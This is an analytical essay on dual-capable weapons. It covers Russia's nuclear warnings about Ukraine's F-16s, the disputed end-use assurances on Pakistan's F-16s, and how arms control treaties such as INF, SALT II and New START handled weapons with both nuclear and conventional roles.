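In July 2023, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented the worst-case assumption as official policy. Asked by the news site Lenta.ru about the possible use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, he replied that Russia could not ignore the F-16's ability to carry them and had told the United States, Britain and France so (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's interview with Lenta.ru online newspaper*, 2023). "No amount of assurances will help here," he said. He also said that in combat Russian servicemen were "not going to sort out" whether each F-16 had nuclear equipment, and that Russia would regard Ukraine's mere possession of the jets as a Western nuclear threat.

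Lavrov's argument is partly reasonable. The crew of an air-defence battery has seconds to act and cannot inspect an aircraft's wiring. An assurance from the US government is also weak evidence, because it would presumably give the same one whether or not it was true. But Lavrov did not ask for stronger evidence, such as a chance to examine the jets before delivery.

He also left out the prior odds of a nuclear mission, which were tiny. Euromaidan Press' *Russian aggressive rhetoric intensifies as Ukraine nears F-16 delivery* pointed out that Ukraine has no nuclear arsenal and that no ally had shown any sign of planning to send it nuclear weapons. Even a former Dutch F-16 with its nuclear equipment intact would have had no nuclear bomb to carry, because American units keep custody of the bombs. If the chance of a nuclear mission was 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), evidence nine times more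 likely if the mission were nuclear would raise that chance only to about 1 in 1,100.

Russian officials kept up the warnings for a year. In March 2024, President Putin said that Russia would have to take the F-16's nuclear capability into account in its operations, and that air bases in other countries would be a "legitimate target" if the jets flew missions from them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putin says he won't start a war with NATO* (2024). In May, when Russia announced an exercise with its shorter-range nuclear weapons, the Foreign Ministry cited the expected arrival of F-16s as one of several reasons. Russia would treat the jets as nuclear carriers whatever their version, according to the ministry's *Statement by the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2024).

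The first jets reached Ukraine around the end of July 2024. The Kremlin's response on 1 August concerned only the conventional war. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin reacts to arrival of F-16s to Ukraine* (2024) quotes its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that Russia would shoot the F-16s down, that they would have no significant effect at the front and that they were no "magic pill" for Ukraine. A third stage of the nuclear exercise began at about the same time, according to the *Ukraine Daily Summary* (2024), a news digest, but the exercise had been under way since May and there is no evidence linking this stage to the arrivals. RealClearDefense (2026) reported that American officials had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture after its repeated threats during the war. Russia thus appears to have correctly treated the F-16s as a few more conventional fighters.

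This supports the view that Lavrov's statement was mainly a threat meant to stop the delivery. When he spoke, the United States had allowed allies to train Ukrainian pilots but had not yet approved the transfer of any jets, according to The Moscow Times (2023), so his statement could still influence that decision. In May 2024, the ministry said it hoped the exercise would keep Western governments from helping Kyiv. Ukraine also already flew the Su-24, a Soviet-designed bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia had not raised a comparable alarm about it.

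Russia may also have been sincerely worried. The statement is weak evidence either way, since a worried government and a bluffing one would both have made it. Russia's behavior after the jets arrived is better evidence, because a government that believed nuclear aircraft had reached Ukraine would probably have done something visible with its own nuclear forces. The exercise is a weak example of such a response, because it began more than two months before the F-16s came, and the ministry's reasons for it also included Western missiles and talk of French troops. It could still be counted as one, since Lavrov had promised a "military-technical" response in June 2023, as TASS's *Russia to give military-technical response if F-16 jets appear over Ukraine* reported. The threat reading is more convincing, although some Russian planners may well have been worried too.

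Russia's nuclear threat failed to prevent the delivery of the F-16s, but it may have helped to delay it. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) concludes that Russian nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid, and that American policy seemed overcautious from early 2023. For the F-16s, the effect of intimidation is hard to separate from practical causes of delay, because pilots needed months of training and the jets need good runways. The effect also seems to have worn off. Perkovich (2026) cites Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, which counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. That is about four a month, so an observer can infer little from one of them about any particular delivery.

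Russia might react less calmly to an F-16 in a war with NATO itself. The prior odds that the aircraft was carrying a nuclear weapon would be far higher, since some of the F-16s could have nuclear missions and the bombs would be nearby.

### The security dilemma

States can alarm each other without any threats or bad intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic account of this problem, explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but it could also use that navy to raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Other states then have reason to arm, their arming looks hostile to the first state, and all of them may end up poorer and less secure although none wanted a fight.

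The security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis argued that this distinction "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma, because peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy and get early warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson wanted to put guns only at the stern of merchant ships, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but not start a fight.

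Few weapons are easy to identify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis considered this too pessimistic, because a fort clearly cannot be used to invade another country. Fighter aircraft are harder to classify, and the farther they can fly, the more useful they are for attack. A dual-capable fighter adds uncertainty about whether its role is conventional or nuclear. If a country replaces 40 old fighters with 40 F-16s to guard its own airspace, a neighbour has to consider that some may be for attack and that some of those may be for nuclear attack.

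Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones is not enough to infer a state's motives. If defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. In the odds calculation, a purchase that peaceful and aggressive governments are equally likely to make has a likelihood ratio of 1.

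Nuclear weapons can also ease the dilemma. Jervis observed that a state that is sure it can retaliate after any attack does not need to match every increase in the other side's forces. By that reasoning, Russia could have safely ignored the 42 F-16s that Ukraine said its allies had promised by 2023, even if it assumed the worst about what they might carry.

### The case for ambiguity

Some strategists regard ambiguity as useful. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance", meaning that a state may hold back from a fight because events could get out of hand, even if nobody has made a definite threat. Ambiguous weapons add to that risk. American analysts have suspected China of using them to make the United States hesitate to attack Chinese conventional missiles for fear of hitting nuclear ones. Chinese experts generally deny this intent, and China has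 mostly kept the two kinds of missile in separate brigades. However, two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, write that China is finding the mixture "potentially useful" and is reluctant to undo it.

In experiments, many people will accept a smaller prize to avoid a gamble whose odds they do not know. A leader who cannot estimate the chance that a missile is nuclear may therefore leave it alone. Ambiguity can also protect the weapons themselves, though it gives an enemy a reason to attack more aircraft. An enemy that could not distinguish the 12 Belgian F-16s that Carver counted as nuclear from the rest would have to destroy all 54 to be sure of destroying those 12.

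Acton accepts that uncertainty can deter, and that a government could reasonably decide the benefits outweigh the risks. But he doubts that leaders will stay uncertain. Like McNamara, they tend to end up assuming that the weapons are nuclear, and may then react to a nuclear threat that nobody has made. Deliberate ambiguity can cause this. If China sent out its nuclear and conventional missiles together to confuse American analysts, Washington might conclude that China was preparing for nuclear war.

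Defenders of dual-capable weapons can also point out that air forces have flown such aircraft since the 1940s, through several severe crises, without a nuclear exchange. This is evidence against the most alarming views of the risk from ambiguity. If ambiguity had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, 75 years without one would have been extremely unlikely.

But the record cannot show that the risk is small enough to accept. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year would still leave a 47 per cent chance of getting through 75 years without a nuclear war, yet it would make a nuclear war in the next 75 years more likely than not.

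Counting years also makes the record look longer than it is, because most of those years provided no real test. Since 1968 the United States has had a policy against flying live nuclear weapons on combat aircraft outside a crisis or conflict, and Russia reportedly has a similar one. An observer in peacetime can therefore be nearly certain that a fighter overhead carries no nuclear bomb. The dangerous cases are crises and wars between nuclear powers, when those policies might no longer hold, and there have been too few of them to support a confident estimate. In one of them, in 1973, a faulty reading from a ship helped to set off a nuclear alert.

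## Promises about use: the F-16s sold to Pakistan

In the 1980s the United States sold F-16s to Pakistan while suspecting it of building a nuclear bomb. The contract barred Pakistan from modifying the jets to carry nuclear weapons. A recipient's promise about how it will or will not use a technology is called an end-use assurance. More than forty years later, outside experts still disagree about whether Pakistan's F-16s have a nuclear role.

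### The sale and its terms

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The F-16s were part of a large aid package that the Reagan administration put together in 1981 to secure Pakistan's help. Officials also hoped the aid would slow Pakistan's nuclear programme, because a country that felt safer would have less reason to build a bomb.

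Pakistan bought 40 F-16s, and the first arrived in 1983. The export models lacked the wiring for nuclear bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F-16 Fighting Falcon* (1998). The contract also forbade Pakistan to add a nuclear capability itself, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*.

Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, also assured Washington that his country would not develop a nuclear weapon. Declassified records in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that American officials soon stopped believing him. In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering parts for nuclear weapons abroad. Zia acknowledged that the information "must be true" and then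 denied everything. Walters thought Zia was either badly informed or the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". That December the secretary of state, George Shultz, warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", but the deliveries of F-16s went ahead.

Zia's promise, like the American assurances about Ukraine's F-16s, was weak evidence from the start. India, the country most at risk, was not a party to the contract. In August 1981 American intelligence reported that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, regarded Pakistan's nuclear programme and its coming F-16s as a "great security threat".

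### The Pressler Amendment and the 28 jets

By 1985 many members of Congress wanted more than Zia's word. Senator John Glenn proposed continuing aid only if the administration certified that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its supporters won a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler. It barred aid and sales of military equipment unless the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one.

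Glenn's wording would have made certification nearly impossible, since Pakistan was clearly developing a weapon. Under Pressler's wording, a president could argue that a country with all the parts of a bomb did not yet possess one. Pakistan later used a similar argument, saying it had not assembled a weapon. In *Pakistan and the F-16's*, a Senate speech with a long written defence of the law, Pressler (1995) replied that by this logic Pakistan could own hundreds of bombs as long as it left the last screw loose on each.

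Reagan certified Pakistan in 1986. In July 1987 American customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy 25 tons of special steel for Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. A court convicted him later that year, and Reagan certified Pakistan again. President George H. W. Bush certified it in 1989 but decided in 1990 that he no longer could.

The decision stopped the delivery of 28 more F-16s. American military aid had financed 11 of them, and Pakistan had paid about $650 million for the other 17 and now had neither the jets nor a refund. (The Federation of American Scientists put the number on order at 71, which probably includes jets that the manufacturer never built.) Pressler had limited sympathy, since Pakistan had known about the law and its own nuclear programme when it placed the order.

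In 1994 the Clinton administration offered to release the jets if Pakistan accepted a verifiable cap on its production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Pakistan declined, and India and members of Congress also criticized the idea. In 1995 President Clinton decided to sell the jets to other countries and give Pakistan the proceeds. In 2005 the George W. Bush administration decided to resume F-16 sales to Pakistan. In July 2006, members of Congress complained that the administration had not consulted them properly about a sale of 36 jets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawmakers Scold Administration Over F-16 Sale to Pakistan* (2006).

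### Could the jets deliver a nuclear bomb?

*The proposed sale of F-16's to Pakistan* (1989), published by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, records a hearing that two House subcommittees held on 2 August 1989 on selling Pakistan more F-16s. Arthur Hughes, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, testified that Pakistan could not turn the jets into nuclear bombers without American help. The nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes the main passage in his blog post *F-16s to Pakistan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Hughes said that Pakistan would have to replace all of the aircraft's wiring and build a mount for the bomb. It would also have to rework the fire control computer, the weapons management system and the mission software so that the bomb fell accurately and the aircraft stayed balanced after releasing it. Hughes said this work "far exceeds the state of the art in Pakistan".

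Richard Barlow, a Pentagon analyst who specialised in Pakistan's nuclear programme, had seen the prepared testimony and told colleagues he doubted it was true. In an interview reported in NDTV's *US Knew Pakistan Could Deploy Nuclear Weapons On F-16s*, he said that engineers and physicists had spent years studying whether the F-16 could deliver Pakistan's weapon. They knew both the aircraft and the weapon's design, and had concluded "without any doubt" that it could. He also said that he had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for a separate assessment of the F-16, and that a Pentagon official responsible for Pakistan had pressed him to change his own paper.

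Barlow gave this interview more than three decades after the events, and he had a personal stake in them. On 4 August 1989, two days after the hearing, the Pentagon told him it was dismissing him. But later statements by people with access to the intelligence support him on the main point. In 1992 Glenn asked Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, whether Pakistan had converted its F-16s for nuclear use. Gates answered that Pakistan seemed interested in making delivery safer, but that "they don't require those changes, I don't think, to deliver a weapon". The National Security Council's *Report to Congress on Status of China, India and Pakistan Nuclear ...* (1993) concluded that Pakistan "probably would rely on its F-16 fighters" to deliver nuclear weapons, and possibly on its Mirage III and V aircraft.

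Lewis reads the 1993 report as evidence that American intelligence believed Pakistan had reconfigured its F-16s. This reading goes further than the declassified text, which predicts which aircraft Pakistan would use but mentions no modifications. If Gates was right, Pakistan could have relied on the jets without changing them much.

Hughes and Gates may both have been correct, because they meant different things by "deliver". Hughes meant delivering a bomb "with any reasonable degree of accuracy and safety", roughly the standard behind American nuclear certification. Gates was talking about whether Pakistan could deliver one at all. In 1998 the Federation of American Scientists described a capability between the two, judging that Pakistan could improvise the missing wiring and drop a bomb on a target the pilot could see.

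For India, only the looser definition mattered. A pilot attacking a city does not need great accuracy with a nuclear bomb, and American safety features mostly protect the bomb's owner from an accident or unauthorised use. A crude delivery would also have served the purpose that the National Security Council thought Pakistan quite likely had for its weapons, which was to shock the world into intervening if India was about to win a conventional war.

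Hughes's qualification was also easy to miss. In *Barlow v. United States*, the hearing officer, Bruggink, summarised the prepared testimony as stating that the F-16s could not deliver nuclear devices without a substantial release of American technical data. That summary omits the words about accuracy and safety. A member of Congress listening to the testimony could easily have formed the same impression.

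Defence Department investigators reviewed the transcripts and found no sign that Hughes had wilfully misled anyone. His statement was probably defensible on engineering grounds, but Congress needed to know whether Pakistan could use these jets in a nuclear war, and his statement was a poor answer to that question.

### Why the safeguards were weak

The safeguards on the sale had three weaknesses. Leaving out equipment did not remove the capability, the United States could not reliably observe later changes to the jets, and the government that had to certify Pakistan had strong reasons not to investigate closely.

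The missing equipment probably made a difference. Without it, a Pakistani pilot would have had a less accurate and more dangerous weapon, and Gates's remark suggests that Pakistan wanted to fix at least the safety problem. But the airframe, engine and attachment points, which Pakistan could not have made itself, were the same as on any other F-16. The wiring was a much smaller obstacle for a country that could build a nuclear bomb. The evidence for this is the judgement of American intelligence and outside experts, since nobody has publicly produced a modified Pakistani F-16.

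American intelligence was very good at watching Pakistan's nuclear programme in general. Hersh (1993) reported in *On the Nuclear Edge*, a New Yorker investigation, that the CIA had obtained complete floor plans for the Kahuta enrichment plant while it was still under construction. The United States also intercepted messages from European companies that might be supplying the programme. An enrichment plant takes years to build and needs imported parts, so there is a lot for spies to find. Changes to a fighter are harder to detect because a few technicians can rewire it inside a hangar. In 1992 Gates could offer only "information that suggests" an interest in changing the F-16s, and he offered to give any further details in secret.

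Some accounts suggest that the Americans knew much more. According to Hersh, a number of senior analysts were convinced that Pakistan had put nuclear warheads on F-16s during a crisis with India in May 1990. If they were right, the United States could fairly easily observe what Pakistan did with the jets. But the Bush administration dismissed earlier press reports of the crisis as exaggerated, and a retired State Department official told Hersh that "there was a lot of oversell going on". Even if the analysts were right about the warheads, that would not show what changes, if any, Pakistan had made to the aircraft.

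The evidence is strongest for the certifying government's reluctance to look. Cutting off aid would have put the Afghan operation at risk, and the Pressler Amendment left the judgement to the same administration that wanted the aid to continue. According to the Wilson Center, Reagan's officials feared that they could not certify Pakistan if it told them the truth about its nuclear work. They therefore had a reason to prefer not knowing. In 1987 State Department officials were worried that Zia would break his pledge "not to embarrass the President", which was not the same as a pledge not to build a bomb.

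Some officials also gave Congress false information. In July 1987 David Einsel, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, briefed a House subcommittee on Pakistan, and Barlow, then at the CIA, contradicted him during the briefing. Einsel's testimony was later corrected in writing. When Barlow's case came to trial years later, the government did not try to defend Einsel's statement, and Barlow's former supervisor testified that he thought the error was deliberate.

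In the officials' defence, Robert Oakley, the US ambassador to Pakistan during the 1990 crisis, told Hersh that Congress had known the essential facts and had "acquiesced" in the aid. A former senior Reagan official argued that nothing could have stopped Pakistan and that cutting off the aid would have been unpopular in Congress. These arguments have some merit. Pressler counted eight occasions on which Congress authorised waivers of non-proliferation laws for Pakistan, and in December 1987, five months after the Pervez arrest, Congress approved another $480 million in aid. But Glenn and Stephen Solarz, who chaired the House subcommittee on Asia, told Hersh that the administration had formally briefed them on only one significant Pakistani purchase, which was already public. Congress seems to have had enough information to be suspicious, and to have been fairly comfortable without learning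 more.

Bush certified Pakistan in 1989, after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, so Washington did not enforce the law as soon as it no longer needed Pakistan. According to Hersh, American intelligence established in early 1990 that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. The end of the Soviet war made the law easier to enforce, and the new intelligence made another certification harder to defend. It is difficult to say which mattered more.

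Barlow's case remains disputed. Bruggink concluded in 2002 that the Pentagon had not treated Barlow unjustly, because his supervisor had wanted to dismiss him months earlier over his work and their poor relationship. Bruggink also found that the CIA had answered truthfully at a separate July 1989 briefing that Barlow had believed was misleading. The State Department's inspector general disagreed with the official investigations that had cleared the Pentagon of reprisal, and in 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the evidence did not fully support their conclusion. The dispute does not settle what an F-16 could carry, but other analysts would have noticed what happened to a colleague who objected.

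### When a buyer has reason to keep its word

A buyer is more likely to keep an end-use assurance if it still needs the seller. Fighters need a steady supply of spare parts, and the National Security Council predicted in 1993 that without renewed American military aid, most or all of Pakistan's F-16s might eventually be grounded. This dependence gave the United States leverage over the jets that did not require trusting Pakistan or inspecting its hangars.

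Pressler acknowledged that the United States still licensed commercial exports of F-16 spare parts to Pakistan after the 1990 cut-off. In 1998, 32 of the original 40 aircraft were still in service. Stricter enforcement would probably have grounded more of them, but it would also have weakened Pakistan's conventional defences, which might have made nuclear weapons more attractive to its generals. Pressler denied that the sanctions had this effect and credited them with persuading Pakistan to stop making highly enriched uranium, which years of aid had failed to do. If so, the success was temporary, because Pakistan produces it at Kahuta today.

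Clinton's 1994 offer was better designed in one respect. It asked for a limit on fissile material, which inspectors can measure at a small number of plants, instead of another promise about how Pakistan would use its aircraft. Lewis thought it a much better deal than the one in 2005, when the United States agreed to sell F-16s while Pakistan went on producing the material. But Pakistan turned down Clinton's offer, apparently because it valued the jets less than the freedom to build more bombs.

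### The jets' nuclear role today

Kristensen and colleagues now describe the nuclear capability of Pakistan's F-16s as uncertain. They cite several credible reports that Pakistan intended to modify the jets despite the contract. They think the older F-16A/Bs, at Mushaf air base, are most likely equipped to carry one nuclear bomb each. But they do not consider the evidence good enough to assign any F-16s a dedicated nuclear role, and their 2025 table of Pakistan's nuclear forces leaves out the F-16s. They think the Mirage III and Mirage V are the aircraft most likely to have that role.

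Experts disagree about which Pakistani aircraft are nuclear-capable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* also lists only the Mirages as operational nuclear-capable aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Pakistan's Nuclear Inventory*, a fact sheet updated in June 2025, still includes the F-16 among the aircraft that experts believe are dual-capable. Pakistan publishes almost nothing about its nuclear forces, and satellite images of its bases rarely show whether a squadron's mission is nuclear, conventional or both. For instance, a large weapons storage complex lies 10 kilometres from Mushaf, but its location is consistent with any of these missions.

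Pakistan may have kept its promise, or broken it without leaving evidence visible to outsiders. It may instead have planned to use the F-16s around 1990, when it had few alternatives, and later moved the nuclear role to aircraft that depend less on American parts. This last explanation fits both the 1993 report and the current estimates, though no public evidence confirms it. Pakistan is now replacing its Mirages with the JF-17, a fighter it builds with China and which its promise about the F-16s does not cover. In 2023, photographs showed a JF-17 carrying what looked like a Ra'ad, a nuclear-capable cruise missile.

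## How treaties have handled weapons with two roles

Arms negotiators have dealt with dual-capable weapons in five ways. They have banned or counted a whole class of weapon regardless of what it carried, required a visible difference between versions, let one side convert its weapons and the other inspect them, accepted a written promise, or left the weapon out of the treaty, as they did with the F-16 and other short-range fighters.

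### Banning or counting the whole class

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. An observer can rarely tell which kind of warhead a missile carries, but under a complete ban nobody needed to know. Once the deadline for destroying the missiles had passed, finding even one would have proved a violation.

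Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit former missile sites at short notice for another ten years. Each side also kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors had to check large loads leaving the plant.

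The ban was workable because the missiles were large, were few enough to list by type and place, and needed special launchers and bases. Each government also wanted the other's missiles gone. Neither lost much conventional firepower, since nearly all the missiles they gave up were nuclear.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and giving them up became a greater disadvantage as conventional missiles became more accurate and China, which never joined the treaty, built large numbers of them in the banned range. The ban also depended on how far a missile could fly rather than what it carried, and range is equally hard to determine by looking at a parked missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia denied it and said the missile had a shorter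 range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a conventional missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia's Oreshnik missile is also in the formerly banned range.

A counting rule is a milder version of the same solution. It sets which objects count towards a limit, whatever they carry. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the United States could put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles, but each would count as one of the 1,550. Russia therefore did not have to work out which warheads were nuclear. The rule restricted the United States little, because it had considered only a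 small number of such weapons and in the end deployed none.

Counting rules are a greater disadvantage to a country that really has moved many weapons to a conventional role. The US Navy rebuilt four ballistic missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Under START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, each still counted as if it carried 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 nonexistent warheads to the US total. New START dropped the four submarines from the count after the United States showed each one to Russian inspectors, who could return up to six times to check that the Navy had not reversed the conversion.

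For bombers, the rules erred in the other direction.

| Treaty and bomber | Warheads counted | Weapons it could carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START, bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 1 | 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles |
| START, American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 | Up to 20 cruise missiles |
| START, Soviet bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 8 | Up to 16 cruise missiles |
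| New START, any nuclear-capable heavy bomber | 1 | Up to 20 cruise missiles on a B-52H |

New START's negotiators wanted to count real warheads, but neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none. The Congressional Research Service explains that the negotiators needed an arbitrary number, so they counted each bomber as one warhead. This rule was very easy to check because it only required counting aircraft, but it was a poor measure of what those aircraft could do in a war. The 46 American B-52Hs that were still nuclear-capable counted as 46 warheads, but they could have carried 920.

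### Requiring a visible difference

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, did not provide for on-site inspections, so each side had to check the other's compliance with satellites and other national technical means. The treaty set a combined limit on missiles with several warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, so the Soviet Union needed a way to tell which American B-52s carried cruise missiles.

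The negotiators used observable differences, which are visible features that distinguish a weapon with one role from a similar weapon with another. These differences are more convincing when they are "functionally related", meaning that they affect what the aircraft can do. For instance, an aircraft with no bomb-bay doors cannot drop bombs from a bay. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers with the airframe of a heavy bomber, and it agreed to give them functionally related differences so that they would not count as bombers.

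A difference can also serve only as a marker. The US Air Force fitted B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles with a curved fairing where the front of each wing met the fuselage. The fairing was meant to be visible from above and did nothing to help launch a missile. The United States could have cheated by leaving it off some of these bombers, but it would then have had to keep Soviet satellites from ever seeing them with cruise missiles under their wings.

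Where the two sides could find no visible difference between weapons, they went back to counting rules. At two missile fields in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had missiles with one warhead and missiles with several in silos that looked alike. It agreed to count all the missiles as having several warheads.

Observable differences suited heavy bombers because each side had only a few hundred, and the aircraft are too big to hide easily and spend much of their time in the open. Altering them cost money and reduced secrecy somewhat. The Senate never approved SALT II, largely because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the Air Force fitted the fairings anyway. In 1986 the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded the limit by putting cruise missiles on one more B-52. SALT II broke down for political reasons, even though its method of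 identifying bombers worked.

Later treaties used the same method. A U.S. Department of Defense document shows that, under START, one sign that a B-1 bomber was not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles was that it had no large blade-shaped antenna on top of its fuselage. New START allowed a country to reuse the vehicle from a mobile missile launcher if it cut off the launching equipment and painted the surfaces visible to satellites in a different colour or pattern.

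### Converting the B-52s

Conversion means changing an object from either role to the other. The B-52H, an American bomber, is the best-documented case of a dual-capable aircraft converted to a conventional role under a treaty.

In April 2014 the United States announced that it would convert 42 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, which would remove them from New START's count. Thirty were in service and 12 were in storage in Arizona. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*, mechanics at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana finished converting the first bomber in the summer of 2015, and it kept all its conventional abilities. The Nautilus Institute (2024), a research group that published a guide to identifying the bombers, reports that the Air Force had completed the conversions by March 2017. It converted 41 bombers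 instead of 42 because an accident had destroyed one.

The changes were mostly electrical, and the aircraft's structure and engines stayed the same. TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* quotes a Russian letter that lists the changes. The Air Force removed a switch and a connection box that a crew would need to enable nuclear weapons. It also fitted a plate to block a replacement switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

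The treaty required nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type to be distinguishable by an outward sign. An Air Force general had earlier told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the modified bombers would have a visible box. Observers instead identify nuclear-capable B-52Hs by a pair of small fins, about 30 centimetres long, one on each side of the rear fuselage. Conventional B-52Hs have no fins there. The fins are reportedly disused antennas from old jamming equipment.

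The fins also let people without access to treaty data tell which bombers had been converted. In March 2023 a reporter for Voice of America wrote that a "nuclear-capable" B-52 had exercised with South Korean forces over the Yellow Sea. Kristensen pointed out that the bomber in the video had no fins, so it was one of the converted aircraft. The Nautilus Institute later used photographs, most of them by aviation enthusiasts, to classify the whole fleet. However, Kristensen learned what the fins mean from Air Force officials, and he knows of no public document that explains it.

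Treaties can give a rival's inspectors better information than an ally's citizens receive. The Nautilus Institute points out that the United States told Russia under the treaty which of its bombers were nuclear-capable, while Australia's foreign minister refused to say whether the B-52s due to visit an Australian air base would be. The minister cited respect for the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons.

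Russia's inspectors had other evidence besides the fins. The United States had to exhibit the first converted bomber, and by Russia's account it did so on 10 September 2015. It had also declared the features that distinguished the converted aircraft in the weapons bay, under the wings and on the outside. The treaty allowed further inspections and barred nuclear and converted bombers of the same type from sharing a base unless both countries agreed otherwise.

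Russia still had to trust that the alterations prevented the exhibited bomber from using nuclear weapons, that the Air Force had made the same changes to the other 40, and that the missing fins were a reliable sign of those changes. Inspectors could get some evidence on the second and third points by comparing aircraft. The first was harder to check because it depended on how electronic equipment worked, which an inspector could not determine by looking at it.

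### Russia's complaint

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, and both countries declared that they had met them. That same day, Russia complained that it could not confirm the United States had made the converted bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons. It made the same complaint about launch tubes on American submarines.

According to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), an unsigned Russian letter that the Wall Street Journal published in January 2019 repeated both objections. The State Department said it had used "conversion procedures in full compliance with its treaty obligations", the Butler Eagle reported.

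The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, according to the Arms Control Association. Counting the 41 bombers and the 56 disputed launch tubes would have put it 97 over the limit.

The U.S. Navy had disabled four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, wrote on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that, as he understood it, the Navy had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and had bolted the covers shut. Russia objected that the Navy could undo this. The United States replied that the treaty did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force.

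Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right. A tube that could hold a missile again seemed to him like an empty launcher, which should count. He suggested that the Navy fill the tubes with concrete if it wanted to exclude them. He softened this view after seeing that the treaty's Protocol allowed a choice of procedures, including removing the gas generator, but he still thought Russia's complaint had some merit.

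The United States had the stronger case under the treaty's wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that a country might have to demonstrate its chosen method of conversion, but the other side had no right to reject it. However, the Protocol also required the country to do the work in a way that let the other side "confirm the results". Together, these provisions entitled Russia to a demonstration but did not guarantee that the demonstration would convince it.

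START had demanded far more destructive methods than these loose rules did. To eliminate a bomber, a country had to cut off the tail and wings and then cut the fuselage in two. To remove submarine tubes from the count, it had to take out the whole missile section of the hull. Podvig understood that New START's negotiators left out such specific procedures partly because Russia complained about their cost. Cheaper conversion saved both countries money but produced weaker evidence.

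The submarine tubes were arguably the more serious problem. Fifty-six missiles could carry 448 warheads at the eight per missile that START assumed. As Podvig points out, negotiators had long known that bomber conversions are never fully irreversible, and observers can also judge whether a bomber has a nuclear mission by watching its base and its crews' training. They have fewer such signs to go on with a closed tube on a working missile submarine.

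The disagreement did lasting damage to confidence in the treaty but did not end it. The two governments considered issuing a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but never did. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years with the matter unresolved. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. By then New START had achieved modest reductions. The Federation of American Scientists calculated in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* that the two countries had cut their deployed strategic forces by about 15 per cent between 2011 and 2018.

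### The bombers after New START

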